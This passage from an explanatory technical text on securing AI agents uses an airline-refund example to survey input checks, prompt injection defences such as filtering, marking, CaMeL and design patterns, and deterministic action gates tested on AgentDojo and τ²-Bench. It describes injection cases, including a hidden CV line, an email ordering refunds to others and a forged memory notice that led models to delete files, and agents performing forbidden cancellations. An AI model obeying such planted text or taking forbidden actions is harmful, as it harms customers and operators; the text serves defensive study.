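Medical screening shows the same effect with real patients. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested their company's system for detecting a form of eye damage caused by diabetes. In their first trial, it detected 93% of cases and wrongly flagged about 9% of patients without the disease. Because 12.3% of the patients had the disease, 60% of the positive results were correct. For a disease affecting 1 patient in 1,000, the same error rates would mean that only about 1% of positive results were correct.

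An older system, IDx-DR, screened lower-risk patients at an eye hospital in Lausanne whose earlier examinations had found no retinopathy. Riotto, Gasser and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice*, report that it flagged 346 patients, 219 of whom had no retinopathy at all, and missed none of the patients the specialists identified.

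Whether a detector with many false alarms is worth having depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm sends a customer to a member of staff, the airline's staff will have 2,093 conversations to catch 95 problems. If an alarm only prompts someone to take another photograph, the same error rate may be tolerable.

### Rejecting poor photographs before diagnosis

Before IDx-DR looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks whether four photographs, two of each eye, show the right area of the retina with adequate focus, colour and exposure. If they don't, the operator tries again.

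For *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary-care sites. Existing staff with no experience of eye photography took the system's pictures after four hours of training. They had three attempts, then three more with drops to widen the patient's pupils. Certified photographers then took more detailed images, which specialists graded without seeing the system's results.

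The system could assess 819 (96.1%) of the 852 participants with a completed specialist grading. Nearly a quarter of participants needed the drops. Among the 819 it assessed, the system detected 87.2% of cases of more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. These figures leave out the 33 people whose photographs it rejected, 10 of whom had the disease. A rejection is safer than a false all-clear, but only if someone sends the patient for a proper examination. The system's maker funded the study, although an outside contractor controlled the software and the results during the trial.

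The share of patients assessed fell sharply at a German diabetes hospital that used neither eye drops nor repeat photographs after a rejection. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) report in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that only 63.4% of 875 patients received a result. Staff could not photograph the eyes of 10.5%, and the system rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. Small pupils and cataracts were common causes. The hospital also included patients with known eye disease, whom the trial had excluded, so the lack of retries may not explain the whole difference.

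Most of the German rejections seem to have been justified. Of all the photographs, the system rejected only 5.1% that eye specialists could grade and accepted 2.8% that they could not. Practice with the camera also reduced rejections. The system rejected 46.9% of one medical student's photographs on the first day and none on the fourth.

Other systems have made more errors in judging image quality. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes one in India that accepted about 46 of the 50 eye images that human graders considered unusable. It hardly ever rejected a patient, partly because it failed to catch unusable images.

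### What the airline can check

The airline agent has no sensors, but the same six checks apply to the records it reads. Free text needs further checks because it can contain instructions.

| Check | What the airline can test | An error that would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Type and unit | The booking time has a time zone and the fare has a currency | A fare of $480 entered as $840 |
| Range | The fare is above zero and below the dearest ticket on sale | The same $840 fare |
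| Freshness | The flight's status is less than five minutes old | A delay that staff have not yet entered |
| Plausibility | The passenger booked before the flight left | A booking time that is one day early |
| Agreement | The booking time matches the card payment | A wrong time that both systems copied from one source |
| Resemblance | The request is similar to those used in testing | A familiar request that rests on a false claim |

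Data can pass all six checks and still be false. Suppose the passenger in the running example booked at 18:00 on 14 May, but a fault in the transfer from a travel website recorded the date as 13 May. Only 21 hours have passed since the booking, so the passenger is entitled to cancel. The gate blocks the cancellation because it relies on the recorded time, which has the correct format, falls within range and comes from a fresh lookup.

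The payment ledger could reveal the error if it shows a card payment at 18:00 on 14 May. As with the two angle-of-attack sensors, code can detect the conflict but cannot determine which record is right, so it should pass the case to staff. If the ledger copied its date from the booking database, the two records will match and the airline will wrongly refuse, with only the passenger's account to suggest a problem. The agent shouldn't cancel based on that account alone, but it can ask for the confirmation email or a bank statement and pass that evidence to staff, who can correct the record.

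## Handling text that may carry instructions

A confirmation email that a passenger sends as evidence of a booking date may also contain a sentence telling the airline's agent to refund somebody else's ticket. Code can test whether a fare is a number between two limits, but it can't test an email this way because almost any sentence could be legitimate in some context. For example, a check of the words alone can't distinguish "Cancel reservation 4471" typed by the reservation's owner from the same words used as an attack on a web page about refund rules.

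### Why a language model mixes up data and instructions

Programmers have already solved a similar problem in databases. Websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL, and many commands include something a user typed, such as a surname. If a website pastes the surname straight into the command, a user can type a piece of SQL instead and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. The database then treats the text as data, even if it contains SQL.

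In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C argues that language models may never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can label some tokens as instructions and others as data, but nothing inside the model enforces the difference. For example, a job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve them for interview, and the model might do so.

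David C therefore recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, as the airline did when it took the passenger's identity from the login system instead of the conversation, but David C doubts that anyone can fix a language model so completely. Developers should reduce the chance of a successful attack and the damage it could do. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

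This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't show how often they fail. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on defences, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become quite a bit better at telling instructions from data but are still very far from reliable.

### Filtering, marking and training

Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. The tasks involve banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Each security test pairs a task, such as paying a bill, with planted text meant to make the agent do something else. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), the benchmark checks the tool calls and the state of the data afterwards to determine whether an attack succeeded. Researchers usually report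 the share of attacks that succeed and the agent's "utility", the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

A filter tries to remove malicious text before the model reads it, using either fixed patterns or a trained classifier. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request endlessly. Determined attackers have defeated published filters, and *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes defences that rely on recognising attacks as fragile. Filters can also keep an agent from completing legitimate tasks. In *CT0* (2026), a fixed-pattern filter stopped all 64 attacks in a small AgentDojo test, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks, compared with 42 without a filter.

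Marking leaves untrusted text in place but puts tags around it or encodes it to show the model where it came from. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. But with one of the agents in *Kairos*, attacks succeeded 28% of the time without a defence and 31% with marking. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text worked better, cutting the rate to 14%.

Developers can also train a model to prioritize the system prompt over the user's instructions, and both over instructions in retrieved documents. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), training a small Meta model this way cut attack success from 4.2% to zero on AgentDojo's easiest tasks. Such gains may be smaller on other tasks. In *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on another model trained to resist injection succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, but 9.0% on a benchmark with less predictable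 tasks.

Newer models resist known attacks much better than older ones. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models in a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents. With no outside defence, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that a zero success rate does not mean a model is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model in a large separate test.

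A model's resistance can also depend on small details of its set-up. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) examines models that have to decide for themselves which instructions to follow. In one experiment, the agent's memory held a forged notice telling it to delete files, and the prompt asked it to analyse the notice first. GPT-4.1-mini deleted the files in 6 of 150 trials with one version of that request and in all 150 with a longer one. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 attempted the deletion in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's servers and in 16 of 74 on another, under the same model name and conditions. Even thorough tests of the airline's agent may therefore not predict how it will behave after a change of prompt or server.

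### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), assumes that attacks on the model will sometimes work. Its guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

The bluntest way to do this is to reduce the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection. While the airline's agent reads a passenger's message, it may do whatever that passenger may do. When it opens a stranger's web page, the harness removes every tool the stranger couldn't use, including the one for cancelling bookings. The rule is easy to enforce but restrictive. If a passenger asks to move a flight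 to fit the dates on a conference website, the agent can read the website or change the booking, but not both in the same prompt.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns that keep more of the agent's usefulness. The airline examples here are invented:

| Pattern | Use at the airline | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of ten fixed actions and never sees the result | Choose the wrong action, if the text is in the request itself |
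| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change what the agent writes in an email, but not whom it emails |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each incoming email and answers only "refund request" or "other" | Get its own email into the wrong pile |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change a value that the reading model extracts |
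| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a whole program before anything reads the text | Change values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the passenger's message once the model has turned it into a fare search | Change the search, but not the reply to its results |

All six patterns limit what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model.

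Fixing the plan in advance works only if the model can tell what it will need. AgentDojo includes a crude version, in which the model picks its tools at the start and the harness disables the rest. In *The Same Zero* (2026), this defence stopped all 576 attacks in the banking tests, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, compared with 87% without the defence. A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, since an agent that does nothing also resists every attack.

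Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, because each click depends on what the last one did. Foerster and colleagues had a planning model write a program with branches for every screen it could foresee, such as a page with a cookie notice and one without. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, against about 5 for AgentDojo tasks, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a benchmark of desktop tasks. A hostile web page could not add a step to the program, but it could mislead the model that read the screen and so send the program down a branch the attacker preferred.

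### CaMeL step by step

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL in 2025. It combines several of these ideas and builds on the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), he explains the newer design with an example about finding an email address, and the same process works for a bank account number.

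Suppose the airline has cancelled a flight and owes a logged-in passenger $480. The passenger writes, "Please pay my refund into the account in my latest email." CaMeL would turn that request into a short program:

```
amount  = get_refund_due()
email   = get_latest_email()
account = ask_reading_model("Find the account number", email)
pay_refund(amount, account)
```

1. The planning model writes this program in a restricted form of the Python programming language. It sees the passenger's request and a description of the tools, but it never sees the email.
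2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the amount from the payment ledger and the email from the inbox. It tags each value with its source and with a list of who may read it.
3. The reading model looks for the account number and must return it in a set format. It has no tools, so if the email contains an order to send out other passengers' records, the model has no means of obeying.
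4. The interpreter tags the account number as coming from the email. Any value that the program later computes from that number will carry the same tag.
5. Before the payment runs, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tags. The amount came from the ledger, so it passes. The account number came from an email that anyone could have sent, so the policy blocks the payment or asks the passenger to confirm the number.

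The last step matters most if a fraudster sent the email. The program would be the same and would run as intended, but the account number would be the fraudster's. Willison's original design had no defence against this, because it protected the choice of actions but not the values used in them.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for payments as a formula: neither the recipient nor the amount may derive from untrusted data. It ranks sources by how far the system trusts them, and a value computed from several sources takes the label of the least trusted one. If the program added the $480 from the ledger to a fee mentioned in the email, the total would be untrusted.

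The rule also blocks legitimate payments. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the electricity bill described in a file. The account number and amount both come from the file, yet the payment is what the user wanted. A forged bill in the same file would have the same provenance.

Asking the user to confirm helps when the user knows the right answer, as most passengers do with their own account number. An employee paying a hotel's invoice may have nothing to check it against. Willison also worries that people who get many approval requests tend to tire and start approving everything.

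### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's creators wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Schmidt Sciences, which helped fund the work, says it can handle most of its intended tasks. Other researchers have since run CaMeL and confirm its security, but report much greater drawbacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted copy of the released code on the whole benchmark, and *Kairos* also covers all four of the benchmark's areas. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) tested the banking tasks with the policies on and off.

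| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed, without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| *Kairos*, policies on | 0.4% (28% undefended) | 40% (87% undefended) |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | None in the completed runs | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | Under 1% of completed runs | 67% and 71%, with two different models |

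All three sources propose rival systems, so the researchers testing CaMeL had less reason than its creators to make it perform well. The tests also used different models. Still, completion rates between 30% and 40% in three separate tests suggest that CaMeL does reduce the number of tasks an agent completes.

Garby and colleagues found that in about two-thirds of the banking tests, the attack needs a tool that the original task would never call, so fixing the program in advance is generally enough to stop it. The policies matter for the remaining third, where the program already contains a call the attack can use, such as a payment. In these tests, turning the policies on roughly halved the number of completed tasks and stopped fewer than 1 attack in 100 that would otherwise have succeeded. That is too little protection against the benchmark's fixed attacks to justify the lost tasks. The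 policies could still be worth using for an airline that pays refunds, because a fraudster who knew the design would target the calls already in the program.

Garby and colleagues' agent avoids much of the loss by letting the program approve a specific untrusted value in advance. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill from a file, the program can declare the account number in it acceptable before anything opens the file. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. One of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation was of the same kind. Checking provenance can't catch this kind of attack, because the user did ask the agent to rely on that file.

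They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program changes a variable only when a customer's balance is low. An unchanged variable then reveals that the balance is not low, but CaMeL labels only variables that change, so it treats the unchanged one as public. Garby and colleagues closed this kind of gap in their own system with a computer-checked proof about how labels spread.

Agents complete fewer tasks under CaMeL, but part of this loss should shrink as models improve, because better models write better programs. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better programs won't help with tasks that a policy forbids outright.

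Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of them. Suppose the airline's booking agent copies a sentence from an email into a message to its refunds agent. The sentence loses its tag on the way, and the refunds agent treats the whole message as a trusted request. To prevent this, they give each message separate fields for instructions and data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In the AgentDojo version with cooperating agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never when the tags travelled between agents.

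### Blocking requests by their source

A system can also use provenance more crudely, by refusing privileged requests from certain sources whatever they contain. Leong tested this on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 3,750 attack trials and 750 benign ones spread over five levels of defence. Without a defence, 18.5% of attacks succeeded, compared with none under full enforcement.

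The software alone produced the zero. It read each source's label and blocked the request before calling a model. Full enforcement also blocked every benign request from a user or a tool for a privileged action. With that setting, the airline's agent would be safe from hostile emails, but no passenger could use it to cancel a flight. Leong has withdrawn several claims made in the paper's first version, but not this result.

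Leong's later experiment used finer controls. Software admitted a memory record only if it carried a valid cryptographic signature, and a separate permit limited deletions to one folder. In 1,350 trials, the software rejected all 750 forged, altered, expired, reused or unsigned records, and no agent deleted a file outside its permitted folder. Legitimate deletions went ahead in 120 of 150 trials, and most failures came from a limit on the models' output length.

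The weak point was a correctly signed record containing a malicious request. When the request was to delete files in the permitted folder, the agent did so in 31 of 42 trials. A signature establishes who submitted a record, but not whether the company wants the request carried out. The airline could have the same problem if an employee pasted a customer's email into the booking notes. The customer's words would then carry the airline's own label, and only a check on the resulting action could stop a wrongful refund.

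## Checking actions before they run

Every refund or cancellation begins as a tool call that software can check before it runs, so the airline can stop a wrongful one without knowing how the model came to request it. Software can check the form of the call, then what the call refers to, and finally whether the airline's rules permit it.

### Form

A schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts. It names each argument, gives its type and can restrict its values. A schema for the cancellation tool could look like this:

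```
{
  "name": "cancel_reservation",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "reservation_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z0-9]{6}$"}
    },
    "required": ["reservation_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The pattern requires a reservation number to be six capital letters or digits, so the harness can reject a call that gives "my Denver flight" instead. Setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out extra arguments, such as a booking time supplied by the model.

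Comparing a call with a schema catches errors after the model has made them. Constrained decoding prevents them. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. With constrained decoding, the software running the model works out which tokens could still lead to output that fits the schema. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

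p′(t) = p(t) / (total probability of the allowed tokens)

Suppose the model has written five characters of a reservation number. It gives "X" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3, and a closing quotation mark 0.2. The quotation mark would end the number one character short, so the software removes it. "X" then has a probability of 0.625 and "7" has 0.375.

With constrained decoding, the finished call will fit the schema unless the model hits a length limit partway through, but its contents may still be wrong. If the model starts a cancellation call before the passenger has given a reservation number, it can't write "unknown" and will probably invent six plausible characters. The invented number passes an ordinary schema check that would have caught "unknown".

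### What the call refers to

Code therefore looks the number up. Most tools do this anyway, since they have to find a booking before they can cancel it. The code should also compare the booking's owner with the logged-in passenger. In τ²-Bench, the simulated airline's policy tells the agent to obtain a user ID but doesn't require any proof of identity. Barres and colleagues wrote a stricter rule for payments, under which passengers may use only the cards, gift cards and travel certificates already in their profiles. Code can enforce that rule by comparing the payment method in the call with the list in the profile.

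### Why a well-formed call can still be forbidden

Suppose a passenger booked an uninsured economy ticket at 18:00 on 14 May. The agent may cancel it at 17:59 the next day but not at 18:01. The two calls are identical, so no schema could accept one and reject the other. Telling them apart requires comparing the current time with the booking record.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a tool as "policy-permissive" if it checks that a call is well formed and that the record exists, but does not enforce the company's rules. The airline tools in τ²-Bench work this way. When the agent requests a forbidden cancellation, the tool carries it out and reports success. The agent then tells the passenger that the cancellation succeeded, and nothing in the transcript looks like an error.

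### A gate for cancellations

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function of three things:

g(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject

The state is whatever the company's systems hold when the agent makes the call, including the time. A gate reads this state without changing it and does not consult a language model. If a gate rejects a call, the harness skips the tool and gives the agent a reason. When several gates apply, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection.

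Here is a gate for the airline's cancellation rules:

```
def cancellation_gate(tool_name, args, state):
    if tool_name != "cancel_reservation":
        return ALLOW               # this gate covers one tool only

    booking = state.bookings.find(args.reservation_id)
    if booking is missing:
        return REJECT("No such reservation")
    if booking.owner != state.logged_in_user:
        return REJECT("Reservation belongs to someone else")
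    if any flight in booking has departed:
        return REJECT("Trip has begun: pass to staff")

    if state.now - booking.created_at <= 24 hours:
        return ALLOW
    if the airline cancelled any flight in booking:
        return ALLOW
    if booking.cabin == "business":
        return ALLOW
    if booking.has_insurance:
        return REJECT("Insured: staff must judge the reason")
    return REJECT("No cancellation condition met")
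```

The order of the lines matters. If the 24-hour test came before the test for departed flights, a passenger could book a ticket in the morning, fly the first leg at noon and cancel the whole trip in the evening.

For example, at 15:00 on 15 May, two passengers hold uninsured economy bookings. The first booked at 18:00 the day before. The second claims to have booked that morning, but the record shows a booking 13 days old. The second case follows task 48 in τ²-Bench, as described in SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a page by the makers of a policy-enforcement tool.

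| Test | First booking | Second booking |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reservation exist? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it belong to this passenger? | Yes | Yes |
| Has any flight departed? | No | No |
| Is it at most 24 hours old? | Yes, 21 hours: **allow** | No, 13 days |
| Did the airline cancel a flight? | Not reached | No |
| Is it business class? | Not reached | No |
| Is it insured? | Not reached | No: **reject** |

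In Reddy and colleagues' tests with two older models, agents with gates handled task 48 correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded at this task in all five of SASY's runs with the policy only in its prompt.

Insurance covers cancellations for health or weather, but if the model supplied the reason as an argument, the gate would have the same flaw as one that relied on a "hardship confirmed" field. The version above sends every insured passenger to staff unless another condition already allows the cancellation, so some people with valid claims will have to wait. An airline that considers those delays worse than an occasional undeserved refund could change the insurance line to allow the cancellation.

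### How τ²-Bench measures success

τ²-Bench has 50 airline tasks. In each one, a second language model plays the passenger, following written instructions that the agent does not see. At the end, software compares the database with what it should contain, so a courteous conversation followed by a forbidden cancellation counts as a failure. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the passenger something in particular.

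An agent may succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. The benchmark therefore reports pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k successful runs, divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

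If an agent succeeds in three runs out of five, its pass^1 is 3/5, or 60%. Of the 10 possible pairs of runs, 3 contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 30%. Its pass^5 is zero because two of the runs failed. The higher values of k should matter to an airline because thousands of passengers will bring it the same problem.

The simulated passengers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations and found 13 in which the passenger's error made the task impossible to complete. Such errors lower scores both with and without gates, so they add more noise than bias to a comparison.

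### What four gates achieved

Reddy and colleagues gave the airline tasks to GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, and ran each task five times. Without gates, the model succeeded in 74 of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

They then added four gates. One enforced the cancellation rules and another the baggage allowance. A third blocked changes to the number of passengers, and the last blocked changes to any record the agent had not yet read.

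| Test | Without gates | With four gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs per task | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs per task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, success in all five runs (pass^5) | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 5 runs per task | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The gain of 12.4 percentage points in the first row has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 21.2, and the 15 new runs per task reproduced it almost exactly. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance.

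Blocking actions helps an agent complete more tasks because the right outcome in many of these tasks is a refusal, and a single forbidden cancellation makes the run fail. If a gate blocks that call, the agent can still give the correct answer, although it doesn't always do so. On one task it kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because nobody has replicated it and its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. In 43 of 250 runs, this newer model still attempted calls that the gates rejected. Performance on three tasks got worse after gates intervened.

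The replication used new random seeds but the same 50 tasks. Reddy and colleagues based their gates on the policy that those tasks test, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller. They did not test whether a firmer prompt would have helped as much, or measure how much of the gain came from the reasons the gates returned to the agent.

### Auditing the gates

A gate's precision is the share of its rejections that are correct. To measure it, Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution for the task and counted the rejection as correct if the solution did not include that call. They also included a fifth gate, for basic economy tickets, which was not in the main experiment.

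| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was deterministic, but it was wrong 40 times out of 42. The free allowance depends on the cabin, the passenger's membership level and the number of travellers, so it is easier to code incorrectly than a comparison of two dates. The overall success rate went up, so nobody would have discovered the problem from that figure.

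Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate, and removing any of the others raised it. But the drop was only about 2 points, far less than the full gain, perhaps because the remaining gates stopped some of the same calls. The audit provides stronger evidence that the cancellation gate made no false blocks than that it accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

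Precision also leaves out misses. A gate that rejected one obviously forbidden call and let a hundred others through would score 100%.

### Tests with other models

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) used the same airline tasks to test a code check built from the airline policy. The check raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, from 39% to 54%. But it made no difference for a smaller, newer model in the same family, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

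Zhang and colleagues also tried showing the larger model the relevant facts without blocking anything, and its success rate reached 52%. Most of the improvement in ordinary service may therefore come from showing the model the right facts. But only the gate blocked every call that broke its rules. Even with the gate, the agent made at least one wrongful change in 35% of runs, down from 54%. The gate had no rule against those changes.

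In a separate experiment with simulated office projects, Zhang and colleagues introduced errors into the state that a gate relied on. The agent completed 98% of projects without a mistake before the errors were added, 41% with about two errors per project, and 6% with six or seven. Because a gate overrides the model, an error in the gate's data can do more harm than the same error in a note the model can ignore.

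Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, report the least encouraging results. They tested ToolGuard, an existing system of Python checks, with three stronger models and measured how often each one succeeded in all four runs of a task:

| Model | No checks | Python checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% |

Sonnet's losses came from false blocks. Of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal, it reliably handled 23 without the checks and all 24 with them. On the 26 tasks that called for a change to a booking, the checks cut the number it reliably completed from 13 to 5. A gate helps less when the model seldom breaks the rules, but its false blocks do just as much harm. Kang and colleagues were promoting a rival system that uses a language model as the checker, so they had little reason to tune the Python checks. Still,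 Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate would have done similar damage.

Checking an action is difficult partly because many rules concern the conversation. Before changing any booking, the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" from the passenger. The booking call is the same whether or not the passenger said "yes", so a check that receives only the call must either block permitted changes or allow forbidden ones. Kang and colleagues count 29 of the airline's 43 requirements as dependent on the dialogue or on what the agent has already looked up.

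Kang and colleagues' figure seems to clash with Hong and colleagues' estimate that code could enforce 74% of requirements. The two teams counted different sets of rules, and code can do more than Kang and colleagues' figure suggests. For example, one of Reddy and colleagues' gates checks the harness's log to see whether the agent has read a record. Confirmation by a typed "yes" is harder to check. In *NOMOS* (2026), which describes software for turning written policies into gates, a rule requiring confirmation would have refused 5 of the 6 booking calls in successful runs.

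An airline can avoid interpreting the "yes" by having the harness display the reservation number and the refund beside a button. The harness can then record the passenger's click, and the gate can compare that record with the call. Each click should authorise only one call, or an approval for one cancellation could be reused for another. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents gates written in the proof-checking language Lean, requires a fresh, single-use confirmation of this kind for sensitive changes in one of its two test environments.

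### When the tool already enforces the rule

The retail tools in τ²-Bench are stricter than the airline tools. The retail cancellation tool checks that an order is still pending and that the reason is valid, and otherwise returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate in front of it would repeat those checks. When Reddy and colleagues added gates on eight retail tasks, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. They trace most of the decline to a bug that made a gate reject corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, where bad calls usually produce errors, a gate that checked calls against the list of available tools had nothing to reject in 200 tasks.

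The gain from gates also depends on how often tasks encourage the agent to break a rule. Reddy and colleagues measured an improvement of 30 points on eight airline tasks chosen because they do, compared with 12.4 points on all 50 tasks. A company whose customers mostly ask about baggage should expect a smaller gain than either.

If the airline controls the cancellation tool, it is usually better to put the rule inside the tool. The rule then also covers any other program that uses the tool. With a separate gate, another program may alter the booking after the gate reads it but before the tool changes it. The tool can avoid this by reading and changing the booking in one database transaction, which the database treats as a single step.

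A separate gate makes sense when the airline cannot change the tool, for instance because it rents its booking system from another company. It is also useful when the airline's staff use the same tool and are allowed to make exceptions that the agent is not.

### Limits that span several calls

Some rules apply to several actions taken together. The telephone company in τ²-Bench lets agents add at most 2 GB of extra data to a customer's line. If that limit is a monthly total, a gate that checks only the amount requested will allow 1.5 GB in the morning and another 1.5 GB in the afternoon. The record for each line includes the data already added, so the gate can add the new request to that amount and check the total.

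For the airline's monthly limit on refunds, the test is:

paid + reserved + requested ≤ limit

"Reserved" refunds are those the airline has approved but not yet paid. If a passenger has received $600 this month and has another $200 reserved, the gate rejects a request for $300 more because the total would be $1,100, which is over the limit. The airline also has to decide whether the limit applies to each account or each person. Someone with three accounts has three allowances unless the ledger also totals refunds by payment card.

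Sometimes a company can store the history in the record itself. In the τ²-Bench shop, changing the items in an order gives the order a new status, and the agent may not modify or cancel an order with that status. A gate can enforce this by reading only one field. One of the 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* is a modify-once rule for the shop, slightly stricter than the written policy.

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. It is most useful against errors that nobody predicted. If a faulty update made the agent cancel the wrong bookings, each call might pass every other check. Without the limit, an unattended agent could make thousands of these calls before anyone noticed.

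The simplest rate limit counts calls in each clock hour, but an agent limited to 100 an hour could make 100 at 10:59 and another 100 at 11:00. A common alternative is the token bucket, in which each call uses up one token, or permit (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads). The bucket holds at most B permits and gains r new ones per minute, so the number of calls in any t minutes cannot exceed B + rt. If the bucket holds 20 permits and gains one each minute, an airline's agent could cancel 20 bookings at once but no more than 80 in an hour. A snowstorm might produce more legitimate requests than that, so the airline would need staff ready to raise the limit.

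### Two agents and one budget

Checking spending against a running total can fail when two agents act at once. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. One tries to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but together they come to $105,000. Database researchers call this kind of error write skew.

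In Sterling's example, each agent knows only about its own spending. Giving both gates access to a shared ledger does not solve the problem if they read it at the same moment:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Total in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate reads $0 and allows $45,000 | | $0 |
| 2 | | Gate reads $0 and allows $60,000 | $0 |
| 3 | Spends $45,000 | | $45,000 |
| 4 | | Spends $60,000 | $105,000 |

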